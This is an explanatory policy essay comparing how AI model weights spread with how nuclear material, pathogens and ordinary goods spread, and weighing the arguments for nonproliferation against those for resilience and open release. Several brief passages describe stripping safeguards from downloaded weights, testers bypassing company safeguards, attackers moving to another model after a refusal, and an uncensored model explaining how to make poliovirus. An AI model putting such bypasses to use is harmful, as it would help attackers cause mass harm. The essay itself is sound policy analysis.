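# Near-zero copying costs: how the spread of software and AI models differs from the spread of weapons and physical goods

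## What it costs to make, copy and use a bomb, a pathogen and an AI model

A trained AI model is a computer file. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce it, but anyone who has the file can copy it for roughly the price of the disk space. Most of the dangerous things that governments have learned to control can't be copied so cheaply. Each nuclear bomb, for example, needs its own uranium or plutonium, and officials can count such material, license it and notice when some goes missing.

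The difference matters because several prominent proposals for governing AI borrow from the control of nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nuclear controls are a form of nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. How well such a policy can work depends a good deal on what the first unit costs, what each additional unit costs, and what it takes to use one.

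### Goods that run out and goods that do not

Economists worked out most of the relevant theory decades ago. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper about economic growth, Romer (1990) classified goods by two attributes. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, as with a sandwich or a kilogram of uranium, and nonrival if it doesn't, as with a formula or a file. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. According to Romer, rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law. Software was one of his examples. A legal ban on copying can make program code excludable, and so can encryption or copy protection.

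Nonrivalry does something odd to production. Write F(A, X) for the output that comes from nonrival inputs A, such as designs, and rival inputs X, such as factories and workers. Multiplying the rival inputs by some number λ multiplies the output by the same number, because the new factories can all work from the old design:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Romer illustrated this with a disk drive. A firm puts 10,000 hours of engineering into a design, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also spends more on the design so that each drive holds more, total storage capacity more than doubles. If the firm priced its drives at the cost of making one more, it would cover the factory and the workers but never recover what it spent on the design.

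If the first unit costs K to produce (the first-copy cost) and each further unit costs c (the marginal cost), then n units cost K + (n − 1)c. For a bomb, c stays high however many a country builds, while for a design or a file it is close to zero. In later work, Romer described the pure case, in which the first unit has a high cost and all the rest cost nothing.

Control over an AI model is fragile because the only real barrier is the cost of making the first copy, which only the first producer pays. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that without legal protection, an owner cannot simply sell information on the open market, since any one purchaser can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the monopoly. The same problem faces officials trying to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. An official who blocks nine out of ten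 shipments of uranium keeps nine-tenths of it where it was, but blocking nine out of ten transfers of a file achieves much less, because the tenth recipient can supply everyone else without giving up their own copy.

Legal protection helps owners keep control of information, but Arrow doubted how much. Using information productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms. In his example, tests show that a certain metal resists heat, and another inventor who then tries chemically related metals is already using that finding. A patent law that made everyone in that inventor's position pay would have to be impossibly intricate. Arrow also argued that if passing on information costs nothing, efficiency calls for giving it to everybody, so the difficulty of restricting it becomes an advantage. That argument is much weaker for information that helps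 somebody do serious harm, and an AI model's file holds plenty of such information alongside plenty that is safe to share.

### Weights, and who holds them

The file consists of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with a small amount of code, the weights make up the model and determine its output for a given input. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes two ways of making a model available. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or an API, a channel for requests from other software. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

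Arrow considered something like hosting. He wrote that the only effective monopoly over unprotected information would be for the original possessor to use it himself, and he thought this a poor arrangement because others might put the information to better use. The internet has considerably reduced this drawback. The provider of a hosted model runs it on its own machines and sells the results, so millions of customers can apply the model to their own purposes without receiving the weights. Arrow also warned that using information reveals it. This still holds to a degree, since a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a hosted one, a technique called distillation.

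The NTIA describes several effects of publishing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model for far less than it would cost to train a new one, and they can remove its safeguards by the same methods. They can run it on their own or rented computers, which protects confidential data but also hides misuse. The developer can no longer see what they are doing or cut them off. Taking the weights down from a public website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and some releases never depended on such a site. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party controls the distribution.

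Even after publishing a model's weights, a developer can still exclude some users. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, its licence required a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months, as Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A cloud company with a legal department will probably comply, but a criminal with a downloaded copy has no reason to, and the NTIA concedes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. The agency sees more scope for legal pressure on large, heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. It also cites a comment from the software platform GitHub that most things posted online remain obscure, which limits their spread because somebody has to find a file first.

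### The arithmetic of copying

The size of K for an AI model depends on which costs are included. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive single training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split development costs into hardware (47–67%), research staff (29–49%) and energy (2–6%). These inputs are all rival goods, unlike the model file they produce.

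Now take c. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each occupies one byte, which is eight bits. The file is then 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, and contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 10⁹ bits each second, so the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. On a connection ten times slower it takes a little under a day.

Real model files are about this size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 3.5 hours at the same speed. The file takes up less than one byte per weight because, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company stores the weights in a format that uses about four bits for each. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of weights. Moonshot AI published them in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model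 weights* (2026).

Each recipient can also make copies. If every holder of the 1-terabyte file sends it to one new person every 2.2 hours, the number of holders doubles each time, growing from one to 1,024 in 22 hours. BitTorrent can be faster, because downloaders start sharing pieces before they have the whole file. Each person pays only for storage and some hours of an internet connection, and the first holder keeps the original. Running the model, however, requires a server full of specialised chips, which are rival goods like uranium, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others.

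### Counting uranium

A bomb's design is also nonrival, but the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that undergoes the chain reaction, costs more. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, mostly for the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made this material. Each additional bomb requires more of it.

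Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. In its *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022, the IAEA sets a "significant quantity" of 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235) and 8 kg for plutonium. These figures are not the least that a bomb requires, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, though people often read them that way. A significant quantity is officially the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", and it allows for losses in manufacture. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget could hardly cover.

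How often inspectors visit also depends on how fast somebody could turn diverted material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium or plutonium already in metal form, one to three months for material still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The method itself is bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes stock of what is there. IAEA inspectors then check the books and make measurements of their own. At the end of each period they look at the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

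MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X everything added, Y everything removed, and PE the measured stock at the end. If an area starts with 500 kg, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If the stocktaking finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a MUF of 3 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the material can be measured. Where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids never balance exactly, so inspectors compare MUF with its expected error. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's standard figure for that error is 1%. On a balance of 800 kg that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity, so measurement error could hide a diversion large enough to worry about. For reasons like this,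 the agency supplements the books with containment and surveillance. Operators at some large plants also draw up balances far more often than once a year.

All of this requires inspectors on site. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the director general estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the attacks, or roughly ten significant quantities. Without access to the enrichment sites, he could not give the stockpile's current size or location. Even so, the agency had a last known quantity, and the stockpile could grow only if somebody ran centrifuges.

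This kind of accounting does not work for files. The MUF equation works because matter is conserved, so a kilogram that leaves a building is no longer in it. Copying a file leaves PE unchanged, so the books still balance after a theft. A log of outgoing data might show the transfer, if the thief failed to evade or erase it, but a later stocktaking will not. Inspectors could not count the copies elsewhere either. They can use a short digital fingerprint of a file to recognise an identical copy, but not to find one, and a slight change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. There is also no significant quantity at which to set an alarm, because one complete copy is all a thief needs.

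Klyman and Piliero draw a similar contrast. Reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice as they cross borders, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release. That seems right for open weights, but it is too pessimistic for a hosted model. Its developer can still guard the weights where they are stored, although a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Klyman and Piliero also note that nuclear technology and AI both depend on finite physical inputs. For AI, these include the chips that train and run models, which an inspector can count.

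### Pathogens copy themselves, with help

A dangerous bacterium or virus falls somewhere between the bomb and the file because it copies itself. A few bacteria in a suitable broth can become billions within a day or two, and a virus multiplies in any cells it can infect. A thief may be able to take a sample from a laboratory freezer that is too small for weighing to detect, then grow as much as the laboratory ever had. Material accounting is therefore little more useful for pathogens than for files. Klyman and Piliero note that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, has no global agency for inspections and enforcement. Politics was a major reason, but the difficulty of counting germs probably contributed.

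A pathogen's genetic sequence can be sent electronically, but the working pathogen cannot. The sequence is a text of some thousands of letters for a small virus and usually millions for a bacterium. Turning it into a living organism takes DNA, cells or growth medium, incubators, protective equipment and experience with such work. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Growing an existing sample is easier but still less reliable than copying a file, because contaminants get into cultures, strains mutate and lose their potency, and samples die in storage.

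The need for DNA creates a chokepoint, a scarce input or step with so few suppliers that someone can control access to it. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that synthesise it, and many of the large suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. Screening misses anyone who buys from a supplier that does not take part, already has a sample, or can collect one outdoors, as with anthrax, which persists in soil. Still, it adds a check between having the information to make a pathogen and having the pathogen. For a downloaded model, the nearest equivalent would be a check on whoever buys or rents the chips to run it.

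Unlike bombs and model files, contagious pathogens that get loose copy themselves inside their victims and spread without anyone deciding to pass them on. Health authorities can only respond with vaccines, treatment and quarantine. Smallpox is the only human disease they have eradicated this way, and two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep declared stocks of the virus.

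For comparison, each car takes new steel and labour to build, and its maker can often trace the owner. A song is a file of a few megabytes that crosses a gigabit connection in a fraction of a second and plays on any phone. An AI model can be copied in much the same way as a song, but a large one is far more expensive to use.

| | First-copy cost | Cost of a further copy | Cost of use | Detectability | Can anyone withdraw copies? |
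|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Billions of dollars, mostly for plants that make fissile material | High; the IAEA's yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | High; needs a missile, aircraft or other means of delivery | High for plants and declared material, if inspectors have access | Yes, if the owner agrees to dismantle the bomb; the material remains countable |
| Pathogen | Low for a natural sample, high for an engineered strain | Low in materials, but takes equipment and skill | Moderate to high; handling and dispersal are difficult, though a contagious strain spreads itself | Low for a vial; DNA orders offer a checkpoint | Laboratory stocks, with the holder's cooperation; after release, only vaccines, treatment and quarantine |
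| Manufactured good (a car) | High; design, tooling and factory | Substantial; materials and labour every time | Moderate; fuel and upkeep | High; serial numbers, shipments and dealers | Largely; the maker can recall the cars whose owners respond |
| Music file | Modest to high; one recording | Near zero | Near zero; any phone will play it | Low for private copies, higher for public sharing | No |
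| AI model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a final training run, and more with the research behind it | Near zero; about 2.2 hours for 1 terabyte at 1 gigabit per second | High for the largest models; chips and power | Low for a stored copy, higher for use on a large scale | Hosted: the provider can end access. Open-weight: no |

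## The case for stopping dangerous models from spreading

People who want to restrict the spread of AI models generally accept that a file is easy to copy, and they see this as a reason to guard it before anyone does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out an influential version of this view. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a training data supplier, when the paper came out.

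They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to deter one another from seizing sole control of it, because each could sabotage the others' projects. They oppose both a worldwide halt to AI development and an American attempt at a monopoly. Their plan uses nonproliferation more narrowly, to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", whom threats of retaliation may not deter.

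### Why a few attackers might be enough

Those who want to stop dangerous models from spreading argue first that some AI capabilities could let a handful of people do harm that used to take a large organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems with the skills of a good hacker or virologist. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a fuller argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Those who could release a plague tend to be highly trained biologists with careers to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo obtained the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it was unable to develop a contagious weapon.

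An AI model could supply some of the tacit knowledge needed to work with pathogens. Amodei worries less about facts, many of which are public, than about a model that coaches somebody through a difficult process for weeks or months, much as a technician helps a customer fix a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

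The argument also assumes that somebody will try. If n people attempt an attack, and each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that ten people attempt an attack each year and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40% in a single year and 92% over five years. With one attempt a year, the figures are 5% and 23%. A restriction that stops most would-be attackers is therefore worth a lot, even if it doesn't stop all of them.

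Nobody knows the value of n. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that few violent people would choose this method, since a pathogen may infect the attacker, is hard to aim and takes months of patient work to make. He considers this weak protection, because motives change and organised terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major attack of this sort as a credible concern.

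*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a proposed safety standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that lone individuals have used models to plan shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used them in combat and in daily operations. Violent people evidently use AI when they can get it, but this is only weak evidence that any of them would stick with a biological project for months.

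Finally, the argument depends on defences being weak, since wide access would do much less damage if defenders could repair every weakness as fast as attackers found it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they can do this for critical infrastructure, because operators may take a long time to install a software fix even after it is written. Defence looks harder still in biology because, as Amodei points out, a contagious agent can spread faster than governments can organise a response. Screening of DNA orders is also unreliable. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He would make screening compulsory in addition to safeguards on AI models, because neither is enough alone.

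### Chips, weights and safeguards

If such capabilities are coming and defences will lag behind them, governments can still limit who has access. Hendrycks and colleagues propose doing this by tracking advanced chips, securing weights against theft, and building safeguards into models.

The proposed controls on AI chips follow the precedent of controls on enriched uranium. Governments would need to know where advanced AI chips are and keep smugglers from delivering them to rogue actors. The proposals include licences for sales, checks that chips are still where the buyer said they would be, and security features in the chips.

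They want AI companies to prevent theft of weights, including by employees, because nobody can undo the spread afterwards. They intend this security to stop terrorists rather than superpowers, which is probably realistic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise concludes that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

Safeguards deal with attackers who can sign up as customers and so don't need to steal anything. A developer can train a hosted model to refuse dangerous requests and can add a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous outputs. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, according to Amodei. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, so he doubts that voluntary action will be enough. FAR.AI's tests found large differences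 between companies, and testers could bypass some safeguards quickly and cheaply. An attacker refused by one model can try another. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese authors, Kyle Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and suggests that the two countries should agree on common rules for what models will not do.

The pillars depend on one another. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so the safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Securing the weights achieves little if the hosted model will help anyone who asks. Neither measure stops a group with enough chips and expertise from training a dangerous model of its own.

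Publishing the weights defeats both the security and the safeguards. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, Lopez Conte (2026) warns that policy has not kept up with the spread of open models to malicious groups. But people who share this concern do not necessarily want a general ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared current models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests. He proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and developers would have to meet strong security standards for their weights. He added that later systems might be more like nuclear material and would then need stricter rules.

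The release of Kimi K3 a month later tested this position. The US government considered taking action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers, and dozens of companies signed a letter against restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business of selling access to hosted models. In a statement Anthropic published that July, Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests should determine whether the open ones carry more risk.

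An article in Tech Policy Press argues that such tests have no force unless dangerous models that fail them are banned. It describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A novice may not have been able to carry out the instructions, but no provider could refuse the request or close the account.

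### Before the first copy escapes

Supporters of nonproliferation can argue that it could work even though copying is cheap, because only somebody who already has a copy can make another. Everyone else has to steal the weights, wait for a release or pay for training.

Security before the first theft or leak matters more for a model than for a physical good. Stopping a second theft of uranium is worth about as much as stopping the first, but once thieves have shared a model's weights, stopping another theft is worth almost nothing. A company may therefore be justified in spending far more to prevent the first leak than any single copy would cost.

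However, a leak from any one holder of comparable weights is enough for a dangerous model to spread. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its weights, the same formula as before gives a 23% chance of at least one loss in a year and 54% over three years. A company that chooses to publish its weights has the same effect as a thief. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

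Supporters also argue that AI's dependence on hardware makes it more like nuclear technology than like music. A large AI model needs specialised chips to run, and training the strongest ones takes far more of them. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Officials can block sales of chips even when they can't find the model file, whereas a music company that has lost control of a file has little left to restrict.

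The comparison with uranium works well for training and large-scale use, but much less well for a single patient attacker. Somebody who wants advice on growing a virus needs one running copy, perhaps on a rented server. A group that wants hundreds or thousands of AI agents to attack computer networks at once, one of Chan's examples, needs much more hardware. In the same Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help arms inspectors. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that attackers may not need a frontier model, given specialised systems and widely available hardware. Other critics point out that falling costs will let more developers train models with a given capability themselves.

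### Terrorists, rival states and the strongest systems

Some disagreements about nonproliferation come from confusing three aims: keeping a capability from terrorists, maintaining a lead over a rival state, and limiting who can train the strongest systems. A policy can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

Keeping a capability from terrorists is hard because every source in every country has to be closed to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim for biological and chemical weapons as keeping such capabilities out of novices' hands. Terrorists could use a Chinese model as well as an American one, so the United States cannot succeed alone. But rivals have some reason to cooperate. Hendrycks told Lawfare, a national security publication, that biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors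 but less interesting to a superpower. Amodei thinks China might agree to safety tests for the same reason. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese authors in the Brookings collection, also sees a shared interest, but he would restrict specific high-risk uses rather than impose broad limits that hold back poorer countries.

This kind of restriction has to last until defences are good enough, which will take longer in some fields than in others. Amodei has some hope that defenders can keep pace with cyberattacks if they invest in it, but he says defences against pandemic viruses will take several years at best. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A delay of that length could give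 software companies time to fix many flaws. If the delay in biology is similar, it is far too short, and governments would need to keep dangerous biological capabilities out of open models for years, perhaps indefinitely.

Keeping a lead over a rival state requires different measures. In the July statement, Amodei named an authoritarian lead as his primary concern and misuse by attackers as his secondary one. He wrote that whether the rival publishes its weights is irrelevant to the lead, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. Protecting a lead also requires weight security that can resist a state's spies, which is a higher standard than Hendrycks and colleagues set. The controls don't have to be perfect,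 though, because a rival that smuggles in some chips still has fewer than it wants, whereas a terrorist group may need only one copy of one model.

The lead also has to last only through a critical period. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years. He has compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he also says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. A lead of a few months would normally give a much smaller military advantage. It could still be decisive if AI systems begin to build their own successors, because the leader might then extend its lead. Much of the case for protecting a short lead depends on that possibility.

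Limiting who can train the strongest systems means restraining friendly companies as well as hostile ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. He rejected a general pause and favoured coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls in place. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers an international agreement to prevent anyone from building AI that can automate restricted research. The agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Stopping such models from spreading is only the second line of defence. Companies would also have to protect their algorithms and data, but this would only delay a forbidden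 project and would not show that nobody was pursuing one. Limits of this kind have no natural end date, since they would have to last as long as the systems were too dangerous to build.

These aims can also conflict. Denying chips to China protects the American lead and, as Amodei argues, hampers the training of models that US law cannot reach. But it may also make China less willing to join the testing scheme needed to keep weapons from terrorists. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would serve none of the three aims directly, because terrorists could still download the models and China would still have the weights and the chips to train the next ones.

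## The case for preparing for the spread, and the case for open release

Most critics of nonproliferation agree that some AI models will be dangerous in the wrong hands, but doubt that anyone can keep them out of those hands for long. Some want governments to use whatever delay they can get to strengthen society's defences. Others go further and argue that withholding a model's weights can itself do harm, because determined attackers will get the capability some other way while many defenders go without.

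### A bomb that needs ever less uranium

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the case for preparing for the spread in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of Hendrycks and colleagues' premises but rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Her objection rests on two cost trends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper every year. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever systems are most advanced at the time, and these remain few and costly. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to control one ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, in any system that has it. Keeping weapons from terrorists is a fixed-capability target, since advice on growing a virus is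 as dangerous from a cheap model as from an expensive one.

Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, matching it would cost about $1.2 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. A rule that covered only training runs above $100 million would still catch the newest frontier models but miss most new models with the ability that prompted the rule.

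Toner compares this to a world in which progress in nuclear technology keeps reducing the amount of uranium a bomb needs. At first, officials could watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear weapons have not developed this way. With AI, Toner writes, something that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

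### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, encourage software companies to build the best available models into defensive tools, and plan for recovery from a major attack. To prepare for pathogens, they could tighten the screening of DNA orders, develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many different viruses, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring. Many of these measures don't require AI. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers them only as examples.

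She suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping a new frontier model private for months or years, and better forecasts can give defenders an earlier start. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for this capability had begun, which means that well over a year of it has now passed.

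Toner's position is closer to nonproliferation than her title suggests. She supports limited delays, and she thinks chip export controls may work for frontier targets. They can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many companies or countries can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. She also leaves the risk of AI takeover out of her argument. Societies have long experience with technologies that give criminals more power, but no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against that risk.

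She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation worry at least as much about takeover as about terrorism, and that they expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only for a short time. If she is right, much of the public disagreement is about how long restrictions should last. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, do seem to want them to last indefinitely.

The plan could fail because defences take too long. If a vaccine factory takes four years to build and the buffer lasts one, the country has no factory for the first three years of danger. Toner admits that very fast progress, or several new threats at once, could overwhelm the strategy. Someone might also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

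### Defences that do not depend on who has the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account of what defenders could do. It traces an AI-related harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards, weight security and restrictions on release act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the last three.

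One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). If the emails arrive anyway, training and warning software make staff less likely to fall for them, and strict access limits reduce what any one employee can give away (defence). If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted on the company's servers make the stolen material less useful to a buyer (remedy).

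The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If each halves the expected damage that remains, the total falls to one-eighth of what it would have been, even though no single measure is very good. This is an idealised case, because the skill that gets an attacker past one measure may also get them past the other two.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. They see adaptation as a complement to restriction, and recommend that companies release models in stages so that others have time to prepare. They cite smoking as a discouraging precedent, since governments took decades to act after its dangers were widely understood.

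Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more critical of restriction. That work treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as something like a separate species. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One technical breakthrough that made training much cheaper could break it, and a country that had trusted it and neglected other defences would suffer more as a result.

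They also expect that holding back the capability would take escalating restrictions: licences for new models, then limits on open weights and even on access to hosted models, and perhaps controls on the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of the restrictions to specify where they would stop, and cite the US government's failed attempt to restrict encryption software as a warning. Their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium goes too far, because training and large-scale use require many advanced chips.

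Cybersecurity is their main example of resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Instead, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, installed fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Some testing tools could find flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

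For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps between having information and having a weapon. They would screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps they find. These measures would help against any attacker, whether or not they used AI.

They concede that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run.

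Governments have done little to build resilience, which is odd if it works so well. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak government. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local institutions to act together, whereas the executive can restrict a few AI companies largely by itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also identifies an incentive problem, because the benefits of resilience are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. A hospital that improves its network security pays the whole bill, but some of the benefit goes to everyone an attacker might have reached through its network.

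Delay helps little if nobody uses it to build defences, and the record so far is poor, which is a serious problem for the resilience argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called resilience the most neglected defence, while expecting highly capable models to remain widely available.

In October 2026, a wave of critical software flaws came to light that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes about open models, described it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also reported that more people and money were going into repairs, and saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Finding and fixing flaws makes everyone safer in the end, but until the fixes are in place, attackers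 can also learn where to look from each published flaw.

### Who has to wait?

Those who favour open release think restriction may make that period worse. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have more to gain from capable models than attackers do. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check their own software before releasing it. A skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. Attackers also have little reason to use a hosted model whose provider watches for abuse when they can download an open one and remove its safeguards. Saxe therefore wants hosted models with strong cyber abilities to be widely available under monitoring, and American companies to publish more weights.

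He supports this by pointing out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without completely changing how they operate. But he wrote in July, three months before Black October, and slow adoption of one kind of tool is weak evidence about tools that find flaws or carry out whole attacks.

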